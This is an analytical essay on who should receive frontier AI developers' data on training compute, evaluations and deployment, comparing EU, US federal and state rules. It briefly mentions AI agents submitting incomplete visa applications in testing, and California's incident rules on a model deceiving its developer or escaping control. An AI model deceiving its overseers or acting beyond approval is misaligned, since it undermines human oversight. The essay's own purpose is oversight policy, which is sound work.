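# Who should collect and hold data on frontier AI training compute, capabilities and deployment

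## What the data are and who has them now

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have data on how much computing power went into training each model, what it can do, and how widely people use it inside and outside the company. Governments want this data to decide which models need scrutiny, researchers want it for forecasting, and competitors want it for commercial reasons.

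Four kinds of outsider could receive the data. A government body could collect them, by law or by agreement. Rival developers could get them directly from one another or through a trade association, which is a body that the companies in one industry fund and govern. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An organisation independent of both government and industry could keep the data. Finally, the public could get the data if developers published them. The holder is whoever receives the data, stores them and decides who else may see them.

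### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. People often confuse this with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes chip performance the car's speed.

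There are two ways to work it out. Take an imaginary developer that runs 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip could do 10^15 operations per second if it never paused, but chips wait for data and for each other, so suppose the developer gets 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and so:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The other way ignores the hardware. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into short pieces called tokens. Each token costs about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how the parameter should change. Some models use only part of their parameters on any given token, so only the active ones count. With 10^12 active parameters and 5 × 10^13 tokens:

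6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Anyone who knows the number of parameters, tokens and chips and the duration of training can combine the two calculations to find the utilisation (the 40%), which is a fair measure of how good the developer's engineers are.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long run that produces the model, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Even this broader count may cover only a small part of a developer's spending on research compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that estimates such figures from public evidence, put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of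 which only some $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. That estimate covers only one company in one year. But because definitions vary, two developers could each report "training compute" honestly and mean very different things, so any reporting rule has to specify what to count.

The developer knows exactly how much compute it used. A cloud provider that rents out the chips knows how many it rented and for how long, which is enough for the first calculation if it guesses the utilisation, but it may not know the parameters or the tokens. The chip seller knows only what it shipped and to whom. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compulsory reporting by cloud providers as well as developers among the policy options, on the ground that compute is easy to measure and report, though its nineteen co-authors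 do not all favour the same policies. The cloud provider is often the developer itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose. All six established technology firms among them, including Google, Meta and xAI, said that they train on their own clusters, so no separate cloud provider has a record of those runs.

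Outsiders can estimate the upper limit on a training run's compute. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits. It rates the largest known site, Amazon and Anthropic's at New Carlisle, as equivalent to roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the hypothetical run above would use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP at New Carlisle. Satellite images cannot show whether anyone has trained a model on the whole site for 90 days or on a tenth of it for 30.

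A rival who knew the real number could estimate the training budget. The imaginary run takes 216 million chip-hours, which would cost about $430 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Epoch AI has done the reverse for Mistral Large, a French model, using the known cost of training and a cloud company's price list to estimate the compute. A chip count also shows how well supplied a competitor is. Combined with a start date, it shows roughly when the run will end, and so when a product might follow.

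Total training compute alone reveals little about the efficiency of the training method, which I suspect developers would least want to disclose.

Total training compute reveals more when combined with other figures. A rival who also knows the number of active parameters can estimate the number of training tokens. A rival who sees another company reach the same test scores with a third of the compute learns that a more efficient training method exists and is worth looking for. Epoch AI makes the related point that if most research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. So a compute total published on its own a year after release looks fairly harmless compared with the chip count and start date of a run still in progress.

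### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, anything from multiple-choice questions to breaking into a practice computer network, and records how many it completes. The resulting data include a score and may also include the transcripts and the test conditions, such as the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the computing time per answer. The same model can score quite differently under different conditions, so a score is much less useful without a record of them.

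The developer usually has the test results first, often before the public knows that the model exists. Contractors and government institutes that test the model have the results of their own tests. Much of this information becomes public at launch. Wan and colleagues found that twelve of their thirteen companies published capability results for their main model. Only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and none disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Risk results were scarcer. Four companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and five named the outside parties they had hired to do such testing. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial incentives, because high capability scores sell the product and bad risk results invite lawsuits.

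The value of these results to rivals depends mostly on whether the model is on sale yet. Once it is, they can buy access and test it themselves. Before then, they could take a strong score as a warning that a launch may be near, and bring forward their own releases or cut their prices. Detailed results would also show them where the model is weak.

### Deployment figures

Deployment figures cover the number of users, how much they use the model, whether they are consumers, businesses or governments, where they are and what they use the model for. They also cover internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of a model, often before public release and sometimes to build the next one. One measure of internal deployment is AI research automation, the share of a developer's research and engineering that its AI systems carry out.

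The developer knows all this for its own app, but other companies also sell access to its models, which complicates the accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that Anthropic counts all the revenue from such sales as its own and pays for the computing capacity. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the capacity, which its partner Microsoft ran. Epoch thinks the choice of accounting treatment may change its estimates of these developers' compute by 10% to 25%. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they lack key information on how intensively their customers' users work with the models. When a developer releases a model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody has a full count of the model's use.

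Almost nobody but the developer can see how much it uses its own models internally, because a cloud provider's bill does not separate a coding assistant used by the developer's engineers from one used by a paying customer. Transparency researchers have barely started to examine internal use, and none of the 100 disclosures that Wan and colleagues look for concerns the share of a developer's research that its own models do. Some information does become public. According to a data insight of October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. But this measures consumption, and a researcher can use ten times as many tokens without getting ten times as much research done.

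A rival could estimate a company's revenue from its usage data. It could also subtract the capacity used to serve customers from the total to work out how many chips the company has left for research. Figures on research automation would help it judge how soon the company's next model might come.

### How much the public can see

Epoch AI has published a list, running to about mid-2025, of 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision, and none of those is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight entries have no numerical estimate, only Epoch's judgement that the model must be above that threshold. Epoch could not tell whether a further 22 models were also above it.

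Where a developer gives no details, Epoch estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the unknown model's compute. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An error of that size is tolerable in a chart of long-run growth, because training compute rises about fivefold a year, but it makes the method a poor way to decide whether a particular company has crossed a legal threshold. Epoch also declines to use the method on reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering and now make up most of the frontier.

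Public data on 2026 models are even sparser. In a summary on its site in September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5.6 and the Claude 5 models were out by then, and Epoch had measured how fast they respond, but neither the summary nor the list of 33 gives a training compute figure for them. Both also lack figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, the two models that PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) placed at the top of one widely used ranking in November. Epoch's full database may have rough figures for some of these models, but in September Epoch knew of none above Grok 4's. If training compute were still growing fivefold a year, some model should have passed Grok 4 by then. Either growth has slowed or outsiders can no longer estimate the compute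 used in the largest runs, and the second seems more likely.

Epoch AI has partly shifted its attention to chips, which it can estimate. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. These estimates are useful, but nobody can work out from them how much compute went into a single model.

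The index by Wan and colleagues is the best source on what companies themselves disclose, though its scores are for models that were current in May 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian press report from October, still described that edition. The table gives the share of the relevant disclosures that each company made.

| Developer and model | Compute | Capabilities | Risks | Usage data |
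|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11% | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 11% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 100% | 50% | 40% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 26% | 40% | 32% | 25% |

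There are nine disclosures under compute, so a score of 11% means a company made only one. For Google and xAI, that one is the statement that they train on their own machines. Writer scores 100% on usage, even though Wan and colleagues state that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. This is probably because a developer gets credit under the scoring rules for saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. Anthropic's 60% reflects more substantial disclosure, including a published analysis of one million consumer conversations.

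Only IBM and Writer published the compute used in their final training run. Wan and colleagues take the wide spread of scores as a sign that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. That is partly right, but IBM puts the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a company with so small an investment to protect gives up little by being open. Wan and colleagues also observe that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

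Companies appear to be disclosing less than they did. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025. The average total score also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 items and tightened others, which makes the two scores hard to compare.

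### Four choices that the debate runs together

Reporting involves at least four decisions, though people who argue about it often treat it as one, for or against. Suppose again that a developer has just finished a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The first decision is whether to collect the figure at all. A law could require the developer to measure its compute in a standard way and keep the record on its own premises, without sending it anywhere. Even this would place a burden on the developer, but an investigator could ask for the record after an accident and find it in usable form.

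The body that requires developers to report data need not be the one that holds them. A ministry could require the reports and have an independent institute store them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes combining the two roles in national registries, which governments would run directly with little outsourcing. Developers would enter a model's training compute, size, evaluation results and several other items before deploying it publicly.

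McKernon and colleagues treat who may see the figure as a separate question. They note that registries in other industries differ in how much access they give the public, approved officials and third parties, and they recommend confidentiality within practical limits for AI. A middle option between full secrecy and full publication is to release only an aggregate, such as a total or average over several companies. Data can also leak from a holder who meant to keep them secret, and Sastry and colleagues count leaks of commercial and strategic information among the main risks of governing AI through compute.

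The last issue is how the data may be used. A government office that receives the 3 × 10^26 figure to decide which models need safety tests could also use it for export controls, industrial policy or a competition case against the company that supplied it. A purpose limitation rule would prohibit this by restricting data to the use stated when it was collected. Without such a rule, a developer might refuse to report even if it accepts the office as the holder of the data.

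## Who receives the data under present law and agreements

Of the American and European rules described here, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to tell a government how much compute they used to train a model, and the government usually has to ask for the exact figure. California collects summaries of some risk assessments. US federal testers get access to the models themselves, by agreement. Nobody routinely collects figures on how many people use a model or what they use it for. To compare the regimes, suppose again that a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, above every threshold they set.

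### The European Union

The AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The heaviest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the law defines mainly by capability. Because capability is hard to measure, the law uses compute as a stand-in and presumes that a model belongs to this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*).

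The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The imaginary run would pass 10^25 FLOP after three of its 90 days, but the developer would have known this long before, because it had to reserve the chips. *Recital 112*, a passage of the act's preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, makes this point about upfront planning. The Commission should therefore hear of a large run at about the time it starts, or earlier.

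This early notice is sensitive because it concerns a run still in progress, but it need not be very detailed. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must provide only enough information to show that the model meets the condition. It could arguably do so by showing that the run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, without giving the planned total. The developer may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then decides. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, so the public can learn which models are on it but not how much compute each one took.

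Developers must record the exact compute figure in their technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must keep this file up to date and provide it on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. Under *Annex XI*, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, the file must include the training compute, training time, energy consumption, number of parameters and number of data points used in training, as well as the main design choices and the reasons for them. For systemic-risk models, developers must add their evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

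A rival would learn much more from this file than from a compute total. The EU has reduced the risk of rivals seeing it by leaving the file with the developer until an official needs it. As a result, the Commission has no running record of compute across the industry unless it keeps asking developers for the data.

Many developers send their evaluation results without being asked because they have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter give the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, normally before they put the model on the EU market. The report covers the risk assessment, the tests behind it, the safeguards and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories update the reports on their most capable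 models at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the act, but has to show this in another way.

Developers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (the act, as quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* page). The code gives its signatories deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

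EU law provides less data on deployment. When the Commission considers whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, the criteria, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the number of registered end users. A model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. But the documentation list does not include user numbers, and no provision requires developers to report them regularly. The Commission would have to request them, and a developer might dispute whether the Commission needs them.

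The act also has gaps in its coverage of internal deployment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as being on the EU market once it is available there in any form, including through use in internal processes that are essential to a product for others or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Other internal use is exempt, but the Commission states that this exemption does not extend to systemic-risk models. A developer that used such a model in its Dublin office would therefore struggle to claim the exemption. If the developer used the model only in San Francisco and had no plans to offer it in Europe, the act would probably not apply. The documentation list also omits the share of the developer's research that its AI systems carry out.

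According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may require developers to provide documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may also test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. It may do this when written information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. These powers took full effect on 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to fine developers, and it has since begun to send information requests.

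ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly.

In return, officials must keep what they receive confidential. The rules, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, protect trade secrets and source code, and they bind outside experts as well as officials. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary, must secure them against cyberattack, and must delete them once they no longer need them for the original purpose. This comes close to a purpose limitation, but the Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality arrangement.

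### The American reporting rule that never took effect

The United States came close to collecting more data than the EU does, and more regularly. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from two groups. Companies developing or planning to develop powerful "dual-use foundation models" had to report on their training plans, security and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

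Commerce began with a single compulsory survey in January 2024. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also administers export controls, proposed to make the reports regular. The proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), had two triggers:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- a cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second

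The imaginary developer's 100,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations per second, for a total of exactly 10^20, so one more chip would make the cluster reportable. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The two triggers therefore fit together well, because anyone with a reportable cluster could complete a reportable run within a month. The cluster trigger would also have covered cloud providers that train no models of their own.

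Companies would have notified the bureau by email every quarter of any such activity planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

Suppose that on 1 March the developer decides to start its run on 1 September. Under the proposal, it would have had to notify Commerce by 15 April. Under the EU's two-week rule, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 March if it intends to offer the model in Europe. The American system would have been slower for runs that a company planned and finished between two filing dates.

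The two systems also count compute differently. The EU's threshold applies to a model's cumulative compute, while the proposed American threshold applied to a single training run, although the proposal defined training to include fine-tuning. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning could have argued that neither run exceeded the American threshold, even though the total was 1.3 × 10^26.

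Most of the information would have come from replies to the bureau's questions rather than from the notification itself. The questions had to cover training activities, ownership of the model's parameters, security measures and red-team results, and could also cover other matters of safety, reliability and national security. The proposal did not list exact training compute or the number of users among the required topics. The bureau could presumably have asked for the compute as part of its questions about training, but user numbers would have been harder to fit into any of these categories.

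The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and would have had to report. It put the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. It also noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold.

The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support national defence. It therefore had to present AI reporting as a survey of defence suppliers. It argued partly that the government needed to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether thieves could steal it. The reports would have served industrial policy as well as safety policy, because the bureau also wanted to know how many companies were building such models, so that the government could judge whether to stimulate development.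 The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) also linked the rule to national security and American technological leadership.

The act prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing such survey data unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. This protects a company more against disclosure than against new uses within government. The proposal did not state a penalty, but under the act a person who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term might concern its executives more.

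AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as still a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never adopted the rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the data but did not repeal the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps renewing the act's powers to gather information, a president could order a similar survey without a new statute.

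### Testing agreements and pledges in Washington

The federal government gets its information about frontier AI mainly through voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article describes these five as every major American frontier developer, which leaves out Meta.

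CAISI tests mainly for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May, some of them on unreleased models. Because it runs the tests itself, it knows more about the conditions behind each score than a regulator that receives only a company's summary.

Tom's Hardware mentions no duty to report training compute or the number of users. No compute threshold obliges a company to join the agreements, and a company can leave without paying a fine. CAISI lacked a permanent legal basis in May, and bills to give it one had not passed. The government can therefore learn what a model does in government tests, but it cannot count on learning how the developer made that model or on receiving the next one.

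An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asked developers for early access to frontier models but did not require it. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) described the order as a retreat from an earlier draft with a much longer review period. By July, Stan reported, officials and companies were discussing voluntary standards on benchmarks, release timelines and who should get access to new models at home and abroad. The order's framework also includes a classified benchmark. Classification makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test or comparing the scores with published ones.

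The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 added voluntary commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that the commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Meta had no CAISI agreement in May, unlike five other companies. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but no court can enforce them.

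Five days later Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, reported that one of Clayton's priorities is a process for companies to report incidents, and that the task force is considering whether to make reporting mandatory. As an example, Clayton cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents submitted through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026.

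The other near-term date is 31 December 2026, the deadline for hiring external auditors. An auditor could see a developer's internal records, including those on its compute and its internal use of models, and might be well placed to check them. But whether the government gets any data depends on what the auditor has to examine and who receives the findings. An incident reporting system would give officials no data on a large training run that went smoothly, because it would cover only things that had gone wrong.

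### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The statute defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing.

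SB 53 therefore covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's rules may miss. But the office receives little information about them. The statute prescribes no format for the summary and does not require figures on how many employees use the model, how much compute they use or how much research the model does. A developer could write that it had assessed the risk and found it low, and an official would have little to compare that statement with.

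SB 53 also requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The visa applications that worried Clayton would probably not qualify. If Washington creates a similar system, the California office may accept compliance with federal rules at least as strict as the state's in place of incident reports under SB 53.

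The statute exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. The public gets more from the developers, which must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. In that report, large developers must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Large developers must also publish the safety framework they follow. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

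New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

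California and New York both use training compute to decide which developers must comply, but neither requires a developer to report the figure. Each company works out for itself whether it is above 10^26 operations. If a developer is near that threshold, outside estimates are too rough to show whether the law applies, and the state has no filing to check. This is less of a problem for OpenAI and Google, which are clearly covered.

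### The regimes compared

The EU collects data on training compute, partly through notifications and partly on request. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have required developers to report at least that a training run had crossed the threshold. The AI Office and CAISI receive evaluation results, while California receives risk summaries. No regime in the table requires regular figures on users, the volume of use, or the share of a developer's research done by its AI systems.

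| | EU AI Act | 2024 Commerce proposal | CAISI agreements | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Never adopted | Voluntary, in operation | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Model above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second | Company's consent | Model above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for most duties | Large developers of frontier models |
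| Recipient | AI Office | Bureau of Industry and Security | CAISI | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Training compute | Notice of crossing the threshold; exact figure on request | Notice of crossing the threshold; more through questions | None reported | No | No |
| Evaluations | On request; sent routinely by code signatories | Red-team results | CAISI's own tests | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Published safety protocols |
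| Usage figures | Only on request | Not listed | None reported | No | No |
| Timing | Two weeks for notification | Quarterly | Before release | Every three months by default; incidents in 15 days | Incidents in 72 hours |
| What the public sees | List of systemic-risk models | Nothing | No fixed publication | Safety frameworks, model reports, yearly incident summary | Safety protocols, yearly report |
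| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

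## The case for compulsory reporting to government

Supporters of compulsory reporting believe that only a state can fill the gaps in the present rules, because only a state can make every developer answer the same questions and punish any that lie. They argue both that developers should have to report and that a government should hold the data. The arguments for compulsion are stronger, and several of them would apply equally well if a body outside government held the data.

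### Which data would go to government

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share commercially sensitive data only with government. Information on risks and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts in universities and civil society.

| Category | What developers would report | Recipients |
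|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, including compute, data and architecture; model capabilities; what people use the models for and how much | Government |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; accidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse; security standards; customer screening; internal review procedures | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

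Officials would therefore hear about a training run before it finished, and they would get usage statistics too.

Developers would receive their rivals' risk reports only if they filed their own. Kolt and colleagues expect this rule to encourage companies to take part and to stop others from benefiting without contributing. But it gives developers little reason to report compute thoroughly, because they would not receive each other's compute figures in return. A company could file good incident reports but vague training figures and still receive everything its rivals share about risks. A legal duty therefore matters most for data that only government receives.

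The categories are also hard to separate, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A technique for aligning a model (getting it to behave as its developer intends) is a safeguard, but it can also make the model more capable. Similarly, test results showing that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks also show rivals how strong the model is.

A government recipient would need tight information security, the technical skill to understand the reports, the legal authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. Kolt and colleagues say governments have yet to develop this combination, so they are setting conditions more than vouching for any existing agency. Their lead author did the work at Google DeepMind and two co-authors were employees there, so at least some people inside a frontier developer thought it acceptable to give a government this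 much information.

The national registries that McKernon and colleagues proposed would get similar figures later, because developers would have to register a model only before its public release. The registries would miss training runs in progress and models used only internally.

If cloud providers had to report as well as developers, an option that Sastry and colleagues list, officials could check one company's figures against the other's. The 100,000 chips rented for 90 days in the earlier run could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations at full speed. A developer that reports 3 × 10^26 operations is claiming a utilisation of roughly 40%, which is plausible. A report of 1 × 10^26 would imply about 13%, and an official with the cloud provider's record would want to know why it was so low. Where a developer trains on its own clusters, the second record would have to come from the chip seller,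 and the check would still require someone with authority over both companies.

### Quarterly filings on AI research automation

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has the most detailed design for a regular report. It would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Every quarter, these companies would file a confidential report with the federal government on the extent to which AI systems carry out the company's research and development. If the level of automation changed materially between reports, they would have to report the change within four business days of discovering it. ARI borrowed this timetable from American securities law, which requires listed companies to publish quarterly accounts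 and prompt notices of major events.

Suppose a developer discovers on Monday 5 October that its AI agents now choose and run experiments without a researcher approving each one. If that counts as a material change, the developer must file by Friday 9 October. Under California's current law, the same change might first appear months later in a summary of risk assessments, and only if the developer thought it relevant to catastrophic risk.

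The main figure in each filing would be the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. If agents design and launch the experiments on 30,000 of a company's 100,000 research chips, and people direct the rest, the share is 30%. An examiner could check the reported share against the logs of the software that assigns chips to jobs. A claim that the agents did the work of 2,000 researchers would be much harder to check, and ARI accepts such estimates only as a supplement. However, the share, like token consumption, measures effort rather than results.

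Developers would also report on human oversight, including the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines. This share can fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. If reviewers check 1,000 outputs a week while the number agents produce rises from 5,000 to 50,000, the share drops from 20% to 2%. ARI would also ask whether people can and do intervene before an AI system's work enters the next stage of research, and whether they have enough time and information to judge it.

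The public would see summaries of only the filings on safety, evaluation and oversight. Trade secrets in the rest would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the government would publish an annual aggregate report. ARI expects its thresholds to cover only a handful of companies, so an aggregate would give them limited anonymity. If five developers average 30%, one whose own share is 50% can work out that the other four average 25%.

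The filings would leave out most deployment figures, such as the number of customers, because they concern the developer's own research. A developer can also report shares of its compute without giving the total.

### From compulsion to a government holder

Supporters of compulsory reporting point out that developers choose what to disclose. Wan and colleagues attribute the scarcity of published risk results to commercial incentives. ARI argues that the same incentive applies to research automation, where the evidence comes from internal deployments that companies prefer to keep private. That evidence bears on the dispute over whether AI systems that help build their successors will set off runaway acceleration or whether the process will stall. Outsiders can hardly settle this with figures that companies release when it suits them. This is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory, but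 it does not show who should receive the data, because a law requiring developers to publish the figures would also stop them from choosing what to disclose.

ARI wants disclosure to be "mandatory and uniform" because figures based on different definitions cannot be added or compared. An industry body could also write a common definition, perhaps faster, but it could not bind companies that didn't join. This is a practical problem, since Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice and had no testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026. The missing companies may also differ from the rest, because developers with bad results have more reason to stay out. Only a legal requirement solves this, but the law could name an independent institute, rather than government, as the recipient.

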